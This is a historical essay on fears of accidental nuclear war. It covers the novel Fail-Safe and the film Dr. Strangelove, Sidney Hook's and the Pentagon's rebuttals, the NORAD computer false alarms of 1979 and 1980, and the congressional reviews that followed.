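Both camps seemed to have something to gain from inspection. Frye's (1960) history of the disarmament talks describes a 1955 Soviet proposal to station inspectors at fixed ground posts, where they would look for preparations for a surprise attack, and Eisenhower's "open skies" plan for inspection from the air. Talks on surprise attack broke down in 1958 because the Americans wanted to discuss only technical matters and the Soviets only political ones. Wohlstetter thought open skies had become useless for detecting a coming attack, because forces on constant alert need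 few visible preparations and a photograph from 40,000 feet cannot show what a missile crew intends to do.

Schelling saw a more limited use for observers. After an accident, each government could invite the other's observers to see that it was not preparing to attack. Simply telling the enemy about the accident and asking him to wait might help. He also foresaw that once both sides had gone on alert, whichever relaxed first would be exposed, so he wanted them to work out before a crisis how to stand down together.

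The communications failure of 24 November 1961 tested some of this. According to the New York Times report that Goldstein and Miller quote, SAC put its bases worldwide on alert for four minutes, and crews rushed bombers carrying hydrogen bombs to the runways. SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, did not alert the president because he suspected a fault in the warning system. He was right, and he could get his bombers ready without committing anyone to war.

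## Why did Fail-Safe and Dr. Strangelove provoke the reply that accidental war was a fallacy?

*Fail-Safe*, a best-selling novel by the political scientists Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, describes an alert that ends with the destruction of Moscow and New York. It came out on 22 October 1962, the day President Kennedy announced that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba, and eleven months after a communications failure led General Power's crews to rush their bombers to the runways. *Fact Fiction*, a hostile article about the novel in Time, quotes the foreword, in which Burdick and Wheeler call the story "true." They wrote that the accident might not happen in the way they described, but that "the laws of probability assure us that ultimately it will occur."

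The philosopher Sidney Hook replied in a short book, *The Fail-Safe Fallacy* (1963), that the novel *Fail-Safe* misdescribed the safeguards and that accidental war was not inevitable. Hook was answering only the novel, because Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* did not open until January 1964. The Pentagon and the Air Force also replied.

### A false alarm, then a false order

Wheeler had published an early version of the story in Dissent in 1959, under a pen name. *Of Bombs And Men Abraham ’59* opens with strategists rather than a faulty machine. The narrator, who is close to the president, remembers laughing at an expert whose proofs showed that the United States should trade away SAC while it was still worth something.

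In the novel, set in 1967, the disaster unfolds like this:

1. Radar picks up an unidentified object near Greenland, and SAC sends its bombers toward their fail-safe points.
2. At the height of the alert, a condenser burns out in one of six "fail-safe machines" at SAC's headquarters in Omaha. The machine transmits the attack code to a group of six bombers.
3. Officers identify the object as an airliner off course and call the bombers back. Nobody has noticed the fault.
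4. A red light comes on in the group commander's cockpit. The numbers on the box match the secret codes that the pilot and copilot carry.
5. The commander, Colonel Grady, radios Omaha to check, but Soviet jamming blocks the reply. He takes the jamming as another sign of war and heads for Moscow.
6. The president eventually reaches Grady by radio. Grady's training tells him to treat such a late recall as a Soviet trick, so he flies on.

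American fighters run out of fuel chasing the bombers, and Soviet defenses cannot stop every bomber. To convince Khrushchev that the attack is an accident, the president promises to destroy New York if Moscow is destroyed, and he keeps the promise.

People correct the false alarm fairly easily. It matters mainly because it puts the bombers in position when the other fault occurs. The crew's checks then fail for different reasons. Comparing codes doesn't help because the machine has sent a valid one, jamming blocks the radio check, and the crew has been trained to ignore a spoken recall. Without that training, an enemy who could imitate the president's voice could turn back a genuine retaliation. Frankel's proposal for destroying missiles in flight ran into much the same problem.

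The machine in Omaha passes on an order that nobody gave, and a human crew carries it out. The machine doesn't determine that an attack is under way, so none of this is machine launch authority.

### A machine that nobody can stop

In *Dr. Strangelove*, a person starts the attack. General Jack D. Ripper, who commands a wing of bombers and believes that fluoride in drinking water is a Communist plot, orders his wing to attack the Soviet Union. He uses Plan R, which lets a lower-ranking commander order retaliation if an enemy has destroyed the government in Washington. Under the plan, the bombers' radios block any message that lacks a secret prefix, which Ripper refuses to reveal. After his suicide, a British officer works out the prefix from his notes. The recall reaches every surviving bomber except one, because a Soviet missile has damaged its radio.

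The Soviet Union, meanwhile, has secretly built a doomsday machine, buried bombs that would make the earth's surface uninhabitable. Computers will set them off if a nuclear weapon hits Soviet territory or if anyone tries to disconnect the machine. Its designers removed human choice because a threat to destroy everyone is more believable if nobody can back out. But the threat can only deter an enemy who knows about it, and the Soviet leader is waiting to announce it at a party congress a few days later.

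The doomsday machine has full machine launch authority, and it works perfectly. It waits for an explosion, so a moonrise or an airliner could not set it off. Better sensors would not have helped, because the computers correctly detect a bomb that does fall on the Soviet Union. But they cannot take into account that the American president tried to stop the attack.

In both *Fail-Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove*, an American bomber that the president wanted to recall drops a nuclear weapon on the Soviet Union. In *Fail-Safe*, Khrushchev can listen to an explanation by telephone and decide not to retaliate, but the call would have been pointless if he had a doomsday machine.

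Kubrick took the idea of a doomsday machine from nuclear strategists. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004), a history of attitudes to technology, describes how Herman Kahn discussed a computerized Doomsday Machine in 1960 and concluded that it had no strategic use. Most readers nevertheless took his discussion to mean that machines alone might start a nuclear war. The doomsday machine was still a thought experiment in 1964, though the Soviet Union later built a partly automated system called Perimeter.

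Kubrick's plot about the general came from Peter George's novel *Red Alert* (1958). George sued over the novel's resemblance to *Fail-Safe* and settled out of court, according to TCM's *The Big Idea Fail Safe*. Under the settlement, the film of *Fail-Safe* could not be released until well after *Dr. Strangelove*, and it opened in October 1964.

### What Hook and the officials objected to

The Pentagon responded two days before *Fail-Safe* went on sale, while the *Saturday Evening Post* was still serializing it. Officials called the accident in the novel virtually impossible, according to Realtime1960s' *Pentagon Denies Possibility of Accidental War* (1962), a reposted news report. They also said the government was spending vast sums to improve its precautions, which suggests they thought the precautions could still be improved. *Time* later published its own list of the novel's errors.

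| | In the novel | According to the Pentagon or Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the fail-safe points | Squadrons arrive together | Bombers arrive singly, at separate points and different times |
| Sending the attack order | A machine can do it | People send coded messages by voice |
| Receiving it | A box in the squadron commander's cockpit | Every pilot, by radio |
| Authority for it | None, because of the fault | The president |
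| If the equipment fails | The bombers may attack | The bombers go home |

Time did not dispute that an unidentified object on a radar screen could send bombers toward their fail-safe points. It had described the real procedure in much the same way in 1958.

Hook's book expanded a review he had written for the *New Leader*, in which he called the novel "intellectually scandalous" and "morally objectionable." He made the same factual charge as the Pentagon. Kenneth Stern, a colleague in Hook's department at New York University, summarized it in an exchange of letters (Stern and Brustein, 1964). Stern wrote that the novel encouraged people to believe that a bomber might start a war because the United States lacked a precaution that it in fact had.

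Hook also objected to the logic of the foreword, in which Burdick and Wheeler moved from the claim that experts agreed an accidental war was possible to the claim that it would happen. Hook replied that a possible failure need not be likely, let alone inevitable. In a later letter, Hook (1964) said he had exposed the novel's claim to truth about "the inescapability of accidental war." *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues*, from the Hudson Institute, the think tank that Kahn helped found, similarly criticizes "doomsayers" who argue that deterrence must eventually fail because it might.

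Hook's political complaint was that if the hysteria spread and the United States cut its defenses, the Communists would grow bolder and concede less at disarmament talks, expecting Western negotiators to give way. The drama critic Robert Brustein quoted this passage to ridicule it, in an answer to Hook that the *New York Review of Books* printed beneath a letter from Josephson, Pickard and colleagues (1964). Hook did not oppose disarmament itself. He had written earlier that the balance of terror might continue until both sides disarmed under controls, and that it was absurd to see nuclear war and surrender as the only choices (Hook, 1962).

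Hook was also angry about the novel's treatment of government scientists. Its villain, Professor Groteschele, advises the Pentagon and wants to follow the accidental attack with a deliberate one. Time's *Potshots at the Pentagon* called him a caricature. Hook thought the portrait slandered people who had served their country faithfully.

The political complaint that the novel weakened Western negotiators, even if true, is not evidence about whether SAC's equipment could cause such an accident.

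Brustein defended the novel even though he thought it was trash. He called it trivial fiction that nobody but Hook had taken seriously, and saw no point in checking its facts. He found Hook's confidence in the military's controls "consoling, if not altogether convincing," but gave no technical reason for doubting it. Hook answered that the authors had presented the book as truth, so it was fair to check whether it was true.

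Hook seems to have been right that some readers took *Fail-Safe* as a guide to the real system. *How Safe is Fail-Safe?*, a July 1963 review in a New Zealand newspaper (Papers Past), told readers that SAC used a protective system called fail-safe and that the novel explained it. Some of Hook's own evidence was weaker. Brustein quotes him as listing the critic Clifton Fadiman among those who vouched for the book's truth, but Fadiman had only called it the most exciting novel he had read in at least ten years.

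When Norman Cousins of the *Saturday Review* asked Burdick whether this kind of accident was possible, Burdick called it "inevitable under the present circumstances." He added that he knew of no scientist with direct knowledge of fail-safe who was not worried. His reply doesn't answer the objection that SAC had no such machine, although the authors had partly guarded against it in the foreword by allowing that the accident might happen differently. His appeal to experts is also weak, because Goldstein and Miller, who shared the authors' fears, wrote in 1962 that there were no experts on accidental war, only students who read the newspapers and the RAND reports.

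### Which accidents could the procedure prevent?

Time accused Burdick and Wheeler of "a complete reversal" of the fail-safe principle, which is not quite fair. The bombers in their novel also turn back unless they receive an order to attack, but a machine sends them one by mistake.

The fail-safe rule guards against lost orders but not against false ones, which reach the crews although nobody gave them. When the Pentagon said that any failure in the apparatus would prevent a bombing, it was therefore describing only failures that stop orders from reaching the crews.

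SAC's published rules also required a series of spoken, coded messages, authenticated at several levels of command, to reach each pilot before bombers could fly past their fail-safe points. Under those rules, Hook was right that a single electronic fault, such as a burned-out condenser, could not send them past those points.

The published rules were incomplete, however. Burr (2010) points out in *The Air Force versus Hollywood*, an introduction to Air Force films from the period, that the Eisenhower administration had begun a secret program to delegate the president's authority in advance for emergencies. The assurance that only the president could order an attack was therefore untrue, or at least left out an important exception. Plan R in *Dr. Strangelove* resembled this program more closely than the public could have known, though the resemblance doesn't establish whether anyone as junior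 as Ripper ever held such authority. Burr also notes that bomber crews had some ability to use their weapons on their own initiative.

People could also make mistakes in sending orders. Burr describes SAC's first test, in 1958, of keeping armed bombers constantly in the air. Crews received frequent radio messages that needed no answer, but a "no test" version of the same kind of message would have committed them to combat. Someone might in principle have sent the wrong version. The crew's authentication procedure was meant to catch such errors, but it depended on people as well as equipment.

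Hook's defense of the procedures does not address false warnings. If a radar falsely indicated an attack and the president believed it, his order to send the bombers to their targets would pass every check, because authentication establishes only that the order came from him. More reliable authentication would just make sure that crews carried out the mistaken order.

According to Hong, bombers took two or three hours to reach the point of no return, which at least left time to discover a mistake. *Fail-Safe* barely touches on the danger of recognizing a false alarm too late, because its officers identify the airliner in time. On false alarms, the novel is closer to the human-judgment defense, which holds that such incidents show the system working because people recognize them as false.

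The novel is less encouraging about people who receive false orders. At each step, Grady conscientiously does what his superiors trained him to do. Putting a person between the computer and the bomb is little protection if that person must follow a rule to ignore the one piece of evidence that matters, such as the president's voice.

### Does "inevitable" survive?

The laws of probability support the foreword's claim only if the yearly chance of an accidental war stays above some minimum for ever. If it does, the chance of avoiding one approaches zero over time, but "ultimately" could still mean a very long time.

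Hellman, in an analysis of the risk that nuclear deterrence will fail for any reason, calculates that a failure rate of 1 percent a year would give a child born today worse-than-even odds of living through a nuclear war in an 85-year lifetime. The chance is 1 − 0.99⁸⁵, or about 57 percent. The same sum with other assumed rates gives very different answers:

| Yearly chance of war | Chance within 85 years |
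|---|---|
| 1 percent | 57 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 8 percent |
| 0.01 percent | Less than 1 percent |
| 1 percent at first, falling by a tenth each year | Just under 10 percent |

In the last row, the total never reaches 10 percent, no matter how many years pass. Hook was therefore right about the logic, since war is not inevitable even though the risk is always above zero. Burdick's remark to Cousins is easier to defend than the foreword, because the phrase "under the present circumstances" allows that governments could change those circumstances.

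The foreword also claims that the probability of accidental war rises as the combination of people and machines grows more complex. If that is true, the yearly risk will not shrink by itself, and the argument could still hold. Later theorists of accidents developed the idea at length, but the foreword offers little evidence for it beyond the supposed agreement of experts.

Showing that a war is not inevitable doesn't show that it is unlikely. In the novel, a false alarm and a stray attack code have to coincide. Suppose the code goes out once in ten years on average, and the bombers spend ten hours a year near their fail-safe points. A year has 8,760 hours, so if the two events are unrelated, they coincide about once in 8,760 years. But if the machine only misfires when an alert brings it into use, the bombers are in position every time a stray code goes out, and the accident happens about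 once in ten years. Arguing about the word "possible" could not settle which case applied.

Officials also overstated their case. In 1962 they had called the accident virtually impossible, but a notice at the end of the 1964 film of *Fail-Safe* gives the Defense Department and Air Force position that "a rigidly enforced system of safeguards and controls" means such events "cannot happen." That is much harder to prove than that they need not happen. Murphy (2025), in *Fail Safe (1964)*, quotes the notice and says that the producers were obliged to include it.

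### What the stories changed

Both sides assumed that the novel was changing public opinion. Hook wrote that the evidence showed a "terrific impact" on readers, and Time thought the novel was meant to send distraught mothers out to picket against the bomb. In another article, Time treated the novel's sales as proof of a deep American dread of war by mistake. Time reported sales of 280,000 copies and a film deal worth $500,000, and TCM puts the eventual total at more than two million copies.

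But people may have bought the novel because they were already afraid. More than a year before it appeared, Kennedy warned the United Nations that nuclear destruction could come by "accident or miscalculation or by madness". Hong also describes residents of Pomona, California, whose automatic garage doors opened during nearby missile tests, and who worried that opening the doors might launch the missiles. Without surveys from before and after the novel's publication, nobody can say how much fear it added.

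The influence on policy is even harder to establish. The 60s at 50's *October 1962* (2012) mentions a collection of "Fail-Safe" papers at the Kennedy Library, with the magazine installments and book reviews. The collection suggests that someone around the president took notice, but it doesn't show that policy changed. Neither Hook nor Burr names a launch procedure that changed because of either story.

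The best-documented response is *SAC Command Post*, a public relations documentary the Air Force made in 1963 and 1964 about its control of nuclear weapons. Burr thinks worry about *Fail-Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove* may have prompted the film, though few production records have turned up. He dates the start of the work partly from a newspaper an officer reads on screen, apparently from June 1963. The narrator explains the fail-safe procedure and says crew members must act together to authenticate an order and release their weapons, but he does not mention the advance delegation of the president's authority.

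The Air Force never used the documentary publicly. Burr suggests that a film celebrating SAC's readiness for nuclear war may have become awkward once President Johnson was trying to improve relations with Moscow. He found no evidence that anyone had shown it, even for training, before the National Security Archive put it online in 2010.

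## What went wrong in NORAD's computers in 1979 and 1980?

The false attacks of 1979 and 1980 began inside NORAD's own computers, while its satellites and radars were working normally. In 1979, a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's screens as if it were real. Seven months later, in 1980, a part failed in a NORAD machine, which then sent out warnings of missiles that no sensor had detected. The failure resembled the one in *Fail-Safe*, where a burned-out part causes a machine to send bombers an order that nobody gave.

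NORAD's computers, in the command post under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, made up a system called 427M. The system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, and was five years behind schedule, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors. Programmers were still developing and testing it while officers relied on it to watch for an attack. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of money, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records.

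### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

On the morning of 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing software with a simulated Soviet attack on a test computer connected to its main system. Part of the simulation crossed into the live warning display, and the main system automatically passed the warning to command posts in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm in a report to President Carter, which Odom forwarded to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

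The evidence doesn't show that anyone loaded the wrong tape into a NORAD computer, though that is the simpler, popular version of the story. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015), for example, says a technician put in a training tape by mistake. This version goes back to newspaper reports based on Pentagon briefings, and the National Security Archive calls it a distortion. There may well have been a tape, because the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) told the NATO allies that part of a "recorded test scenario" had gone out by mistake.

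A NORAD review board, which worked much like an aircraft accident investigation, spent four months looking for the cause. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, summarized its report in a letter to the Air Force's chief of staff. The board concentrated on a device called the Message Generator Recorder, and after a final test on 14 February 1980 it still could not make the device fail in the same way. Hartinger left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. At the White House, Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, called the official explanation "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball" in a note recorded in the State Department's *National Security Policy*.

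It is still fair to call this a human error in the broad sense, because people had connected a simulation to a live warning system, and GAO blamed the procedures. But nobody established exactly how the simulation data reached the live system.

The false attack was convincing because the simulation was meant to resemble a real attack. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, and Brown wrote that more than 200 of them appeared to come from submarines. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes a recognizable pattern of a strike on the American command system and nuclear forces. The officers could not dismiss it, so they began the procedures for a mass raid, and the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference.

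SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly, and within a minute their officers noticed that it did not match NORAD's display. The satellites were working but had detected no launches, and the radars had picked up none of the submarine missiles. Brown told Carter that the conference had judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* counts eight minutes from the first false data to NORAD's assessment and says the data flowed for three minutes. The two counts may start and end at different points.

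By then, at least ten fighters had taken off to defend against bombers. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a plane from which the president could direct a nuclear war, had also taken off, without Carter on board. Accounts conflict about how the nuclear forces responded. Wright says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Forden says only that Minuteman crews received a preliminary warning, which could be consistent with Brown's account. Brown had an interest in reassuring Carter, but his message was secret and Carter could check what it said.

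The State Department was less careful, telling the allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose research the National Security Archive draws on, found that there had been no such alert.

Secretary of State Vance (1979) passed Carter a protest from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who wanted such errors ruled out, "not 99 but all 100 per cent." Brezhnev was also disturbed by press reports that nobody had told the president at the time. The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable." Yet Carter had privately made much the same complaint, writing on Brown's report that the alarm "should have been reported to me immediately."

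### Zeros that turned into twos

The alarms of 1980 began with a message that NORAD sent continuously to check its circuits to the other command posts. Hart and Goldwater explain that this message had the same format as a report of a real attack, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. A single wrong digit would therefore turn the line check into a warning of attack.

A minicomputer called a multiplexer took the main computer's results and arranged them into these messages for transmission. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, traces all three alarms of May and June to this minicomputer, which had begun replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Investigators blamed a 74175 chip, which cost 46 cents.

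A 74175 chip stores four binary digits. In binary, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so a chip that repeatedly gave the third digit as 1 instead of 0 would turn zeros into 2s. The official accounts do not describe the fault in this much detail, but this error would explain most of the numbers on the screens.

| | NORAD | SAC | Pentagon | Its substitute in Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | None | 2,020 | None | 9,000 |
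| 3 June | None | 2, then 200, later 2,020 | 200, later 220 | None |
| 6 June | None | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 |

It would not account for the 9,000 or the 6, which each need two wrong binary digits (9 is 1001 and 6 is 0110). Pavel Podvig, who reconstructed the alarms in 2023 for the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, also notes that random 2s do not explain these numbers.

A basic error check, such as a parity bit, would have caught many of these mistakes. A parity bit is an extra digit that records whether the number of 1s in a message is odd or even. The digits 0000 contain zero 1s, an even number. If they arrive as 0010, the number of 1s is odd, and the receiver rejects the message. But a parity check would have missed the 9, which is 1001 in binary, because it contains two 1s.

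A cyclic redundancy check is more powerful. The sender treats the message as one long number, divides it by a fixed number and sends the remainder with the message. In ordinary arithmetic, with 97 as the divisor, 0000 leaves a remainder of 0, while 2020 leaves 80 and 9000 leaves 76. A receiver that was sent a remainder of 0 would reject either 2020 or 9000. The sender has to calculate the remainder before the message passes through the faulty chip. Otherwise the remainder would match the wrong digits.

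Before the false alarms of June 1980, NORAD's software did not adequately check that outgoing messages matched the main computer's results, and its officers could not see what the other command posts were receiving. Their own display got its data by a different route, so it never showed the false missiles. After the alarms, NORAD added a check on outgoing messages and a way for its officers to see what the other posts received.

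### Thirty-three minutes on 3 June

The fault first appeared on 28 May, when false numbers appeared at SAC for only six seconds. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began a technical investigation. Six days later, the false numbers reappeared and lasted much longer.

Podvig's timeline of 3 June combines Brown's memo, the Hart and Goldwater report, a Pentagon fact sheet and a NORAD talking paper from the National Security Archive, *3/6 June False Indications*. Most of the times given to the minute come from the NORAD paper, which lists them three hours ahead of Washington time, in a time zone Podvig could not identify. The times below are in Washington time.

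| Time (a.m.) | Event | Where the accounts differ |
|---|---|---|
| 2:21 | The Pentagon's screen briefly shows missiles that pose no threat | Only NORAD's paper mentions this |
| 2:25 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, and 200 after 18 seconds | Hart and Goldwater say 2:26, and that SAC telephoned NORAD |
| 2:27 | SAC sends crews to their aircraft to start engines | |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything | |
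| 2:29 | SAC orders "Posture 5," possibly the order to shut down engines | Brown's memo omits this |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles | |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon convenes a missile display conference | |
| 2:40 | NORAD judges the data false | Brown's memo puts NORAD's assessment later |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon convenes a threat assessment conference | Accounts give different reasons |
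| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off | Hart and Goldwater put this after NORAD's final assessment |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack | |
| 2:57 | The threat assessment conference ends | |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert | |

The second conference is the hardest part to explain, because NORAD had already found the data false nine minutes earlier. According to Hart and Goldwater, the duty officer wanted to end the incident and make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous. The conference prompted the Pacific plane to take off, and it stayed in the air for several hours.

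The president's command plane did not leave the ground. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, it taxied into position and an officer held it there because the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens. In *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (White House, 1980), a note about the alarm three days later, Odom wrote that the plane "did not move." Podvig sees a possible conflict between the two accounts, but they describe different alarms.

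### Why contradictory screens helped

The faulty chip changed the messages at random, so different command posts received different numbers at different times. In a real attack, the four posts would have seen much the same thing. Hart and Goldwater found that the officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the posts' displays disagreed, and the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack.

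Some of the numbers were absurd. Shortly after the first conference began, a display showed that 220 land-based missiles had already landed, though nobody had reported an explosion.

If the fault had put the same wrong number into every message, the officers would have lost one of these clues. In November they had lost two, because the simulated attack reached the command posts at the same time and followed a plausible pattern. They could still check the sensors, so direct connections from the sensors to SAC and the Pentagon were very important. On 3 June those connections were most useful for checking the warnings of submarine missiles, because the radars that watched for them reported directly to both, whereas BMEWS did not.

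SAC acted anyway because its duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack, whether or not he believed the display.

### The fault returns

After 3 June, NORAD installed a program to catch the error and block it. It also returned the computers to that night's configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and the program failed to block the error. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles. Bomber crews started their engines again, even though the command posts had kept a telephone line open since the first alarm to identify false data quickly.

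NORAD rejected the warning about three and a half minutes after it appeared. The false numbers continued for about ten more minutes, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. GAO lists a threat assessment conference for that day, but this seems mistaken, because Odom wrote that afternoon that the alarm had stayed below that level.

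The evidence that the 46-cent chip caused the June alarms was strong but not conclusive. Ford Aerospace, one of the system's contractors, concluded that it was responsible. Technicians had found tarnish on its pins, but several laboratories ruled that out as the reason it failed. In July, Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Intermittent faults are often hard to reproduce, so the failed tests do not rule out the chip, but they make its role less certain than accounts usually suggest.

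### Who woke Brzezinski?

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, a White House staff member who later became defense secretary. Brzezinski told him that Odom had telephoned at three in the morning to report 250 incoming Soviet missiles. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide, and asked Odom to call back with confirmation. Odom called back and raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before he meant to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

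Gates wrote that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer, which suggests the alarm of 9 November 1979, and the National Security Archive gave that date in 2012. But Forden says the November alarm began shortly before nine in the morning. The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at 2:25 a.m. Washington time, and the numbers on SAC's screen, 200 and then 2,020, are close to those in the story. Odom also monitored that night's conference call, which he described as "eerie," according to the National Security Archive.

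The Pentagon woke Odom with another early-morning call on 3 October 1979, because a radar had reported a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon, though only one (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022). Odom told Brzezinski in a memo later that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that the duty officer should technically have brought Brzezinski into the call. Brzezinski was therefore presumably not on it.

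The June date fits best, though not perfectly, and the detail about the tape may come from the November alarm. If Odom first heard of the June alarm through the threat assessment conference, NORAD had already judged the data false by the time he telephoned Brzezinski. Brzezinski would then have been preparing to wake the president over an attack that NORAD had ruled out.

### Repairs, and what they could not fix

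NORAD's main response to the November alarm was a separate $16 million test center in Colorado Springs, where programmers could simulate attacks using computers that had no connection to the live system. The center began limited work in September 1980. Keeping simulated and real data apart was a wider problem, though. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) reports that on 5 March 1980, equipment matched a simulated target to a real one during tests of a new West Coast radar site that was not yet in service.

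After the June alarms, NORAD changed its line-check message so that it no longer looked like an attack report with the numbers set to zero. An alarm now sounded in NORAD's command post whenever a real warning message went out, and a new display showed what the other posts were receiving. The Air Force checked more than 3,000 wires and corrected wiring errors. SAC's duty officer received new instructions that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

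In November 1979, people let a simulation reach a live system. In 1980, a part failed, and a badly designed message with too few checks turned the fault into a warning of attack. Neither case involved a sensor mistaking a harmless object for a missile, as Thule's radar had done with the moon. A radar did make that mistake on 3 October 1979, when it detected a piece of a rocket falling out of orbit and set off Odom's early call.

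Dual phenomenology guards against a mistake by one sensor, but in these cases the error entered the system downstream of the sensors. A computer authorized to launch on NORAD's processed warnings could have fired on 9 November 1979. If it had also required matching data directly from the satellites and radars, it would not have fired unless the same fault had corrupted those data too.

Odom did not think repairs to the computers were enough. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, a memo to Brzezinski after the June alarms, he asked for an outside commission because he did not want to leave the review to the Joint Chiefs and SAC. He also wanted command posts and communications that could survive a large attack, so that a president could respond at a time of his own choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD."

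## What did Congress conclude from the NORAD alarms?

Two weeks after the last of the June 1980 alarms, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two members to investigate: Gary Hart, a Democrat from Colorado, where NORAD has its headquarters, and Barry Goldwater, a conservative Republican from Arizona. They reported in October that NORAD's electronics had produced false warnings, but that people had correctly judged them false and the country had not been close to nuclear war. A House committee and the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, focused on the computers and were much more critical.

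Officers briefed Hart at the NORAD and Pentagon command posts, and committee staff visited SAC and interviewed Pentagon and Air Force officials. Most of Hart and Goldwater's evidence therefore came from the organizations they were investigating. Hart had already questioned NORAD about the November 1979 alarm, according to the National Security Archive. When he asked why nobody had told the president at the time, officers answered that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false.

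### Thousands of conferences, four of them serious

The senators published the first detailed count of how often the command posts had conferred about possible attacks.

| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences on possible threats | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences, which bring in the president | 0 | 0 |

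Officers discussed a possible threat to North America about every five days in 1979 and every two or three days in the first half of 1980. The senators did not explain the increase.

The total of these figures overstates the number of false alarms. The routine conferences dealt with harmless things that the sensors had really detected, or with changes to the sensors. Even a possible threat could be a real missile. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, to train its troops. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that launches from there were not unusual, but that the area where one of these missiles might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. That led to one of the four threat assessment conferences. The others followed the falling rocket part of October 1979, the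 simulated attack that November and the chip failure of 3 June.

The count of four covers only 18 months. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, described an earlier threat assessment conference on 21 June 1978. It lasted seven minutes and ended when NORAD found a computer error in a radar system. Odom thought an attack very unlikely from the beginning, because that radar would have been one of the last sensors to detect a real one.

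The figures are weakest on the kind of failure the senators were investigating, because NORAD kept no records before June 1980 of false data produced by its own computers and communications equipment. Its spokesmen thought such errors might happen two or three times a year, but there had just been three in ten days.

### The case for the people

Hart and Goldwater accepted that such a complicated system would sometimes produce wrong data, and that the work required computers. But trained people evaluated the data at every step, and only they could order a response. "In a real sense the total system worked properly," the senators wrote, because the people had corrected the machines' errors.

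They also defended SAC for sending crews to start their engines, because senior leaders would have to make many more decisions before a bombing mission could begin.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown had made much the same case to President Carter after the November alarm. In the report Odom forwarded, Brown found "considerable reassurance" in how people had behaved and praised a design that let human judgment override computer mistakes. Brzezinski told Carter that Brown considered the system vindicated.

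Brown told Carter that the new alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious," according to the Department of Defense memo of 7 June. He still trusted the human safeguards to prevent anything irreversible, but he worried that officers who had seen repeated false alarms might ignore a real one. He wanted to be "brutally honest internally" while making repairs with little publicity. Six days later, he wrote a memo that suggested answers for the press and said there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer information. Time reported this when the memo became public.

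Brown had also asked computer experts from private companies to examine the system. He summarized their view in the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), an August memo to Carter. They doubted that anyone could make such a large system failure-proof, but concluded that the June events "by themselves could not have led to an improper use of nuclear weapons."

In the same memo, Brown wrote that he thought the alarm had lasted longer because NORAD's officers, who were the best qualified to recognize the false data, could not see it. The system also contained 552 circuit boards similar to the one that failed, all commercial rather than military quality. Brown warned that if the same fault recurred, the simple error checks added since June would probably still let some false messages through. NORAD was using a backup computer until programmers could install stronger checks.

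### Who was to blame for the computers?

Hart and Goldwater complained that the government bought missile-warning computers under the same rules as computers for payroll records. A typical upgrade took five to seven years, and the equipment was usually obsolete before anyone used it. They wanted to exempt missile warning from these rules. They also objected that four Air Force commands shared the management of the system, and recommended putting one commander in charge of its resources. But they thought the officers who decide whether an attack is under way should remain separate from those who respond to it. They admitted that hardly anyone had studied this question.

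Jack Brooks, chairman of the House Government Operations Committee, took the senators to mean that the purchasing rules had caused the alarms, though they had not said so, and asked GAO to investigate. He had a personal interest in the answer because the rules came from a 1965 law known as the Brooks Act.

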